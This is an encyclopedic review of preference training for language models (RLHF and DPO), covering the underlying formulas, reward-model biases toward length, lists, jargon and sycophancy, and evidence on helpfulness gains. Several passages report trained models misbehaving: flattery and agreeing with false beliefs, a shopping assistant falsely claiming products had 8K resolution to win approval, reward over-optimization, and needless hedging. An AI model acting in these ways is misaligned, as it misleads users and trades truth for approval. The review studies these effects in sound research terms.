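# Preference training of language models: gains in helpfulness and side effects on style

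## How preference training works, and the claim about it

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, using comparisons between answers. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train the model on them to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The two main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers credit the method with much of what makes an assistant usable, while critics blame it for a recognisable style of long answers, lists, stock words, hedges and flattery.

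### From base model to comparisons

Preference training starts with a base model, which developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably respond to a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, which would be a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

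Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The model learns to respond to requests, and it also learns the style of the examples. Good examples are expensive, though, and for qualities such as tone there is no single correct answer to copy. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers move on to comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

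Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered with just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered, "As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President of South Africa", then added that political positions can change and advised checking recent sources. The rater chose GPT-4's answer (A) over Flan-T5-XXL's (B).

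Zuma left office in 2018, so A is right and B is wrong. But A is also 33 words long, while B is two, and A opens with a stock phrase and ends with a caution. The rater records only that A beat B, not why. Most of the dispute over preference training and style arises because that reason isn't recorded.

Projects differ in who chooses between answers and how. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time and agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers at Anthropic to pick the more helpful and honest of two replies, and mostly let them decide what those words meant. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be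 better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Some preference data are built without comparing the answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. For the version that reasons at length before answering, every "chosen" answer came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and every "rejected" one from a far smaller Qwen3 model, on the assumption that the large model's answer is usually better. The data therefore also reflect any other differences between the two models' prose.

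A rater is whoever makes the choices that become training data. Raters may want different things from readers, who use the finished model's text.

### From comparisons to a changed model

In RLHF, developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

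$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the scores of the two answers, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the chance that a rater prefers A. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

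The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both would change no prediction, so a score has no meaning by itself and does not indicate that an answer is correct. For the question about South Africa, fitting pushes the score of A above that of B, but the formula does not specify which qualities of A should raise its score. If the chosen answers across the dataset tend to be both more accurate and longer, the reward model can improve its predictions by giving higher scores for accuracy, length, or both.

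Reinforcement learning follows. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the language model towards answers that score well. It pursues this objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

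Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The model from which training started, normally the SFT model, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over the prompts and the model's own answers. The second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its start, as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same answers. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. If training doubles the probability of answer A, the logarithm is 0.69, and the penalty on A is 0.07 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$ but 0.7 points at $\beta = 1$.

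Developers include the KL penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, note that optimizing a score for positive sentiment without such a constraint would lead to incoherent text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a follow-up on summaries, reports a failure that is more worrying because it is gradual. It compares models trained against one reward model under a range of KL penalties. Light optimization produced summaries that raters liked better. With more optimization, the reward model's predictions diverged from raters' actual preferences, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

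DPO reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the model which best satisfies the objective determines the rewards behind it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of B from the score of A. They could therefore write the Bradley–Terry formula with the language model's own probabilities in place of scores:

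$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Before training, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 50%. Training then raises the probability of A relative to B, and the largest updates come from pairs that the model still orders wrongly. In the South African case, training favours the whole of A, including the right name, the opening phrase and the closing advice, over the whole of B.

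Many recent recipes add a last stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. The question about the president could be used in this stage if the checker looked only for the name "Ramaphosa". Some developers use this stage in place of RLHF. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers did so because every prompt in that stage had an automatic check, so they didn't have to train a reward model and accept its errors.

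The last stage sometimes involves taste too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style and length among the things a developer may want to reward besides correctness. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, about a fifth of the prompts in the final stage were general chat, and another language model graded the quality of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty in that stage and found that training stayed stable. The last stage does not necessarily undo the effects of earlier ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user too readily) more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through the final stage.

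### The claim and its five parts

The common claim is roughly that preference training makes models more helpful but, as a side effect, gives them writing habits that people dislike. This claim contains five assertions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Gain*: preference training makes the model more useful.
2. *Change*: the style of its answers differs from what it was before.
3. *Cause*: preference training, and no other stage, produced the difference.
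4. *Unwanted*: some identifiable group of people would prefer to be without it.
5. *Tied*: no available method gives more of the gain without more of the unwanted change.

A few invented variations on the South African question show how far the assertions can come apart.

Suppose raters compare only two-word answers, such as "Jacob Zuma" and "Cyril Ramaphosa", and choose the correct one. The trained model then names office-holders more accurately without changing its style, since it still replies in two words.

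Suppose the finished assistant ends every answer with advice to check recent sources, which the base model never did. If the contractors who wrote the SFT examples ended their answers that way, and the habit was just as common before preference training as after it, it would be a mistake to attribute the change to preference training.

In another case, preference training does change the model's answer. The model used to give only the president's name, and now it adds the year the president took office. Readers say they like having the year when asked about it. The term "side effect" is best kept for changes that the designers did not aim for and that some identified group does not want. Nobody has complained about the added year, so it is not a side effect.

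Finally, suppose preference training causes the closing advice and readers find it tiresome. The developer removes the pairs in which only the chosen answer had such advice, then trains again. The new model no longer gives the advice, but it is just as accurate and readers find it just as useful. The advice was a side effect that the developer could remove with a second training run. It would be part of a trade-off only if every attempt to remove it, by any available method, lost some of the gain from preference training.

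Everyday complaints often treat a *change* in style as proof that it is *tied* to the gain in helpfulness. Someone notices that assistants write alike, knows that they went through RLHF, and concludes that making them helpful made them write alike. The *gain* itself also needs careful measurement, since a rater who likes long answers will report an improvement whenever answers get longer.

### From the alignment tax to complaints about style

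Some early preference training aimed to change style. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the model's continuations to those it produced before this training in more than 85% of cases. In the researchers' experiments on summaries, the models also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which was not intended. The researchers offered two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some raters used it as a quick check that a summary was accurate, which may have taught the models to copy.

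In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described a general concern that alignment, or making a model helpful, honest and harmless, might reduce its performance, an effect they called a "tax". They tested a mild intervention that involved no preference training, a long prompt containing fourteen example conversations. On Python programming problems, the prompt made small models noticeably worse and models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters somewhat better.

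Ouyang and colleagues then found such a tax in RLHF itself. Their models scored lower than GPT-3 on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible continuations) and on translation from French. Raising $\beta$ lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training worked much better. It reduced the declines on all the tests, though some remained on DROP, SQuAD and translation, and raters liked the answers about as much as before. Bai and colleagues reported severe taxes only for small models. Their two largest models improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt and scored about the same on tests with them.

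Researchers tested early on whether the gains from preference training are tied to a loss of ability, and mostly found that they are not. Some models still lost ability, however. Interconnects' 2024 essay *How RLHF works, part 2* quotes the developers of the Qwen models as finding that DPO raised human preference but lowered benchmark scores, and suggests that the data were probably the cause.

Complaints about style grew once the public could use assistants. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model is "often excessively verbose and overuses certain phrases". It attributed this to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimization of the kind seen with summaries. It reported no experiment that separated these causes from the effect of the example conversations used in SFT, so its explanation is an informed diagnosis by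 people who knew the data. In 2025 the complaint was flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had withdrawn an update whose answers were "overly flattering or agreeable" and was revising how it used feedback. Interconnects objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer", because style has value of its own and people may reasonably want a model that is more fun to use.

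A loss of ability and a change of style require different evidence. If the base model names Ramaphosa when asked who is president of South Africa and the trained model names Zuma, the trained model has lost some ability, and an answer key is enough to show it. If both name Ramaphosa but the trained model adds twenty words of caution, an answer key can't show whether its answer is worse, because that depends on who is reading and what they want.

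Style and substance can be hard to separate. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of the question affected scores far more than their prompt did, so a lower benchmark score can partly reflect a mismatch in format. Style can also make an answer less helpful. When Ouyang and colleagues asked their model what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. They suspected that the model answered this way because they had instructed raters to reward humility.

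## What helpfulness and style mean, and where they overlap

Developers usually describe the gain from preference training as helpfulness, but they use that word for at least four things. A rater may prefer the answer to another (*approval*). The answer may be true (*correctness*). The user may accomplish what they set out to do (*user success*). Or the user may still be glad of the answer after seeing how things turned out (*endorsement*). Preference training optimizes approval, and developers hope the other three will rise with it. They often do, but a gain in any one of the four doesn't guarantee a gain in another.

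### Where the four senses come apart

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see each product's features. Another language model played the customer and judged each conversation as soon as it ended. Over the course of training for approval, satisfaction rose, but the assistant became less correct and the value of the purchases fell. In one example, the customer needed 8K resolution, and the trained assistant wrongly claimed that two of the three products had it.

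The same project shows that users can approve of an assistant at first but not endorse it later. People who used an assistant trained this way rated it 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding what to buy, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs, and the regret rate was 64%. Liang and colleagues trained a second assistant on judgments made after a simulated outcome. It was rated 3.69 at first and 3.71 in hindsight, with a regret rate of 23%. The two assistants' ratings were therefore about equal at the point when a rater would normally choose.

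A model's correctness doesn't guarantee its users' success either. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned multiple-choice test questions into conversations between a person and a chatbot. When the models answered the test on their own, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points. When people asked the questions, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried to answer unaided. Users' questions were more ambiguous than the test's, and users also caught some of the models' mistakes, which were more frequent in the weaker model. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy on its own and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45.

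In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied both approval and user success. They gave each of 162 people one of six models to use. Beforehand, each person read a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The quality of people's work depended on the model, not the description. Changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt, and performance did not predict these changes. Participants rated a whole session, so their ratings are only a rough guide to choices between two answers.

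Users can also succeed at a task in a way they wouldn't endorse, as when someone finishes an exercise without learning from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied this in high-school mathematics. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems but then scored 17% worse on a test of the topic. A version that gave hints without answers raised practice scores by 127%, but those students did no better or worse on the test than students who had practised alone. If the students wanted to learn the mathematics, the problem is clear without asking them what they endorsed. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that AI lets students skip the work that leads to learning.

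A correct answer isn't always one the user would later endorse. For example, a customer might ask an assistant which television is the cheapest with 8K resolution. The assistant names the right one, and the customer buys it but then finds that nothing they watch comes in 8K.

If "helpful" just means that raters choose the answer, then whatever raters reward is helpful by definition, including padding. A style habit that wins comparisons could not count against helpfulness, and it would make no sense to ask whether helpfulness required it. The claim of a trade-off is therefore only interesting if "helpful" has one of the other three senses, or refers to the approval of people other than the raters.

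### What counts as style

The content of an answer is the claims, questions and advice in it, and its style is whatever can vary while that content stays fixed. As a rough test, two versions differ only in style if someone who has read one would find nothing new to believe or do in the other.

Style can still be useful under this definition. Countable features such as length aren't always matters of style, because an answer can gain fifty words by repeating itself or by adding three facts. Four cases raise some difficulties for the definition.

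Suppose instructions for changing a tyre are written once as a paragraph and once as numbered steps, in the same words. The numbering is style, because the content doesn't change. But it also contributes to user success, because someone who looks away to work on the car can easily find their place again and may finish sooner. Numbering a list of the benefits of exercise doesn't help in this way, because readers don't need to return to a particular benefit, and the numbers suggest an order that doesn't exist. A program that counts lists would score the two cases alike.

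Some products in Liang and colleagues' shop had no stated resolution. A caveat saying so is content, since a buyer who needs 8K would act differently without it. Readers also learn from GPT-4's "As of my last update", in the answer about South Africa's president, that the information may be old. But if an assistant attaches the same caution to every answer, the caution keeps its meaning and loses most of its use, because readers can't use it to tell doubtful answers from safe ones.

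**A friendly tone.** Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot that was either warm and encouraging or brief and direct. Both versions gave the same route. With the friendly version, 76% found the embassy, against 62% with the direct one, and people were more satisfied with the conversation. Tone may help some people to keep going, but the experiment did not isolate it, because the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when users seemed confused and added remarks about landmarks. A further 158 people, who clicked through plain written directions without a chatbot, did best. Not everyone enjoys warmth, either. In a small pilot on exercise coaching for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction were higher for the chatbot without empathy,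 while the median rating for ease of use was higher for the empathetic one.

Agreeing with a user's false belief is a fault of content, although people often discuss it together with flattery as a fault of style. If a user writes that Jacob Zuma is still president and asks when his term ends, an answer that goes along with this asserts something false, whether its wording is warm or curt. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzes what predicts people's choices between answers, and it treats matching the user's writing style as a separate feature from matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. The second feature was consistently among the most predictive.

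So some stylistic features add to helpfulness only if helpfulness means approval. Stock words, repetition, lists that readers don't need to search and cautions attached to every answer could all be removed without making an answer less correct or harder to use. Other features, such as the layout of a procedure and vocabulary that suits the reader, are partly what makes an answer helpful, because an answer that its reader can't follow hasn't helped. A specific caveat also helps, but as content. Warmth doesn't affect correctness, but it may affect success for some users and tasks. Agreeing with a false belief makes an answer less correct even where it raises approval, so removing that agreement is a change to content rather than style.

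### Changing one feature at a time

As the South African example showed, a choice doesn't reveal why someone made it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates this with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet, but under the Bradley–Terry model both reasons are equally plausible.

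More data won't settle the matter if features tend to occur together. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, imagine a collection of reviews in which the negative ones also contain more typos. A reward model that dislikes typos and ignores sentiment would still give the positive reviews higher scores on average. One remedy is to adjust for style statistically, by regression. Another is the counterfactual method: take an answer, change one feature, hold everything else fixed and see whether the judgment changes. The two versions form a minimal pair. Averaged over many pairs, the difference in score is the average treatment effect of the feature:

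$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0) \,\big]$$

Here $y_1$ is an answer with the feature and $y_0$ is the same answer without it.

In practice only one of the two answers exists, and researchers ask a language model to write the other. Language models often change more than they are asked to. Reber and colleagues took a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos, and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. This increase could be mistaken for evidence that the reward model penalizes reviews that begin with a vowel.

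Reber and colleagues correct for the unwanted changes by rewriting twice. They had GPT-4o turn the new version back into one that began with a vowel, then compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the vowel was zero, as it should be. The correction assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of everything else. When they applied it to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be largely an artefact of the simple comparison.

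The reverse test changes an answer's style and keeps its content. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ran this test on a benchmark of personal preferences by paraphrasing the answers and checking whether reward models still ranked the same ones higher. They mostly did, which suggests that their rankings on this benchmark did not depend on wording.

Training on carelessly built pairs can harm a reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a set of pairs meant to contrast polite answers with less polite ones. The polite answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedging words, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the less polite answers did. After the reward model was trained on this set, its scores correlated more strongly with hedging (0.26, up from 0.07).

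### Five features tested on models and people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues applied the double rewrite to five features that critics often associate with language models: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were about language-processing research.

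GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again. The two rewrites formed the pair. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of comparisons called Skywork, scored both texts. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. They were paid online workers, except for the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves.

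Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. The table gives the skew of the reward models and of people, then the effects, in percentage points, of an attempted fix.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Change in models' skew after repair | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
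|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 89.5% | the same | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | a little below people's | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, but this is the weakest evidence of a fault because people preferred those answers just as often. Their 60.1% preference for longer answers is more of a problem, since people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. On average, models and people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. The commercial judges were also biased toward sycophancy, preferring the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs when people were evenly divided.

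Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the features in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The models may well have learned a preference for these features from the data and exaggerated it, although these correlations can't establish where the preference came from.

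To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which remained the rejected one. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For two features, they also mixed in some ordinary examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

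Miscalibration clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness, where the intervals exclude zero. It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy because the models had not favoured those features more than people did, so the repair overcorrected. A joint repair for length, jargon and vagueness reduced the models' preference for longer answers to 45.2%, still well above people's, and lowered their RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

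The winner and the altered loser in each new training pair still differ in everything that separated the original answers, so these are not minimal pairs either. The reward model is also never trained on a case in which the feature belongs to the better answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that making a reward model less sensitive to such cues can reduce its accuracy when the cues are correct. It tests a different debiasing method on a benchmark where the worse answer has the more elaborate style in hard comparisons and the better answer has it in easy ones. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3% on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6% to 74.0% on the easy ones.

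### Whether the rewrites hold content fixed

Some of the five features overlap with helpfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with a sentence saying that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, that resistance training builds the muscle and that stress involves cortisol. A reader could learn something from these additions, though GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer and "change *nothing* else", which is only possible by padding.

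Rewriting twice can't remove this problem. It cancels changes that happen in both directions, such as corrected spelling, but lengthening tends to add facts and shortening tends to delete them. This unwanted change depends on the direction of the rewrite, which breaks the first of Reber and colleagues' assumptions. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite and that someone has to judge the results by reading them. The length experiment therefore shows that the reward models favoured the longer versions more than people did, but not whether the models responded to the number of words or to the added detail.

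The instructions for varying vagueness change the content of the answer. GPT-4o is told either to touch on a wider range of aspects without detail or to go deeper into the most relevant one. By the definition above, the resulting answers differ in what they assert, so people who dislike the vague versions are judging substance. Sycophancy can involve both style and substance, since the instruction to validate the user's perspective can produce a compliment or a changed verdict on modern art. Adding jargon is closer to a change of style alone.

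Structure should be the clearest case, but the published prompt for making an answer less structured is word for word the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error. If the researchers did use that prompt, the plainer versions could have kept their lists, and the 89.5% would measure something other than structure.

Human raters also agreed less on some features than on others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, but they count a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so the figure can't fall below 67%. A score of 71.9% implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six, fewer than the one in four expected if they had chosen at random between the two answers. The overall preference for shorter answers is still clear enough, but the majority's verdict on any single pair is a poor standard for calling a model wrong. Agreement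 on vagueness was 85.7%, which implies unanimity on more than half the pairs, though those raters were the researchers themselves.

Later designs address some of these problems. *RM-Bench* (2024), the benchmark with the easy and hard comparisons, has three versions of each answer: a short one with only the key information, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Going from the first to the second changes how much the answer tells the reader, so this comparison has the same weakness as the length rewrites. Going from the second to the third comes much closer to changing only the form. *DynaCF* (2026) works in the opposite direction from Bharadwaj and colleagues. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize its formatting, verbosity and tone, then measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the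 sensitivity to zero, which is convenient for training but records "no effect" in the cases where style and content are hardest to separate.

Minimal pairs are most trustworthy when the edit is small enough to check by eye. Deleting a closing caution that appears on every answer, or replacing one stock word, is unlikely to change the content, but asking a language model to make a whole answer longer or more general is much more likely to.

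## How large the gain is, and how much of it is length and formatting

Raters clearly prefer a model's answers after preference training, and the best-known figures are still from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with SFT and RLHF, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples of following instructions. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

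These figures include some improvement that came from SFT rather than preference training. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a model that had SFT but no preference training. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a lead of 1.0, while the 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7. If leads add up as the formula assumes, nearly three-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3 came from preference training and the rest from SFT.

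Contractors who had supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 about as strongly as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned its own raters' tastes. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should stay within a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. This comparison is also with GPT-3, so SFT may account for part of the reduction.

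### The same model before and after

Some developers now publish scores after every stage of training, which makes it much easier to isolate the effect of preference training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Ettinger and colleagues used the same order for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without first reasoning at length. The table gives scores just before and just after DPO.

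| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.7 → 68.7 | 82.6 → 84.8 | 51.0 → 69.3 | 69.0 → 82.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 |
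| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.4 → 78.6 | 87.3 → 88.4 | 69.8 → 72.9 | 80.8 → 85.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model's approval) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |
| Safety tests (average) | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

AlpacaEval is the only test here that measures approval of an answer as a whole. A language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of wins, corrected for length. AlpacaEval scores rose the most, by 21 to 28 points. The mathematics gains of 9 to 15 points are harder to attribute to taste, because a program checks each result against a known answer and gives no credit for lists or a friendly opening.

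DPO also lowered some scores. Safety scores fell in three of the four models, and the smallest Tülu got slightly worse at programming. The largest Tülu, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on MATH before the final stage raised it to 67.3. Correctness can also rise while approval falls. The final stage raised Olmo 3.1 32B from 86.6 to 93.4 on MATH but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8.

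The preferred answers often came from larger models, but an experiment by Ettinger and colleagues suggests that imitating better answers doesn't fully explain the gain. DPO needed a clear contrast between the answers in each pair. Their SFT model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks, and training it on an older set of comparisons raised this to 55.5. They then built new comparisons with more capable models, but nearly all the answers were good, and the average was 55.4. Including weaker models' answers and always rejecting the worst one raised it to 57.4. Adding pairs that matched a large model's answer with a small model's raised it to 60.4.

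Answers that differ widely in quality also tend to differ widely in style. In about a fifth of these pairs, before any filtering, the preferred answer was more than 530 tokens longer. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues dropped conversational pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on MATH and on AIME, a mathematics competition, although the staff who tried it almost uniformly preferred it. So some of the benchmark gain depended on length. Length wasn't graded, but a model that writes out more steps solves more problems.

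*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still uses this recipe, applying the same Instruct SFT and DPO data to a model with a different internal design.

### What users get done

Approval and benchmark scores are both indirect measures of what people accomplish. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this directly for programming in *The RealHumanEval*. They gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve tasks in an online editor. Some worked alone, some had a model that suggested code as they typed, and others could ask a model questions in a chat window.

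People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The average was 78 seconds shorter with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds shorter with CodeLlama-34b and 60 seconds shorter with GPT-4o, but only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant. The smaller CodeLlama-7b saved no time. No group completed significantly more tasks than the people without a model, possibly because the session was so short.

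People's preferences were a poor guide to which model helped them more. They accepted 5% of the suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, against 9% from CodeLlama-7b, and rated the larger model as less helpful (3.3 out of 10 against 4.2). But with the chat versions, they finished tasks about 23% faster using the larger model. Mozannar and colleagues think that slow replies and suggestions that ignored the surrounding code may have put people off.

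One comparison in the experiment is close to a before-and-after test of chat training. One group of participants got code completions from base models, and another used a chat window running versions of those models trained as assistants. Participants rated the chat versions significantly more helpful but did about equally well with either. The two groups also used different interfaces, so training may not explain the difference in ratings. Some participants found the assistants' style a nuisance, and one asked the developers to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only".

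*ChatBench*, the 2025 experiment in which people put test questions to chatbots, also compared finished models. Neither experiment measures how much more a person achieves with a model after preference training than before. The evidence that preference training raises approval is much stronger than the evidence that it helps users succeed.

### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much RLHF improves answers other than by making them longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a model wrote both of the conversational replies being compared, with instructions that made one better than the other.

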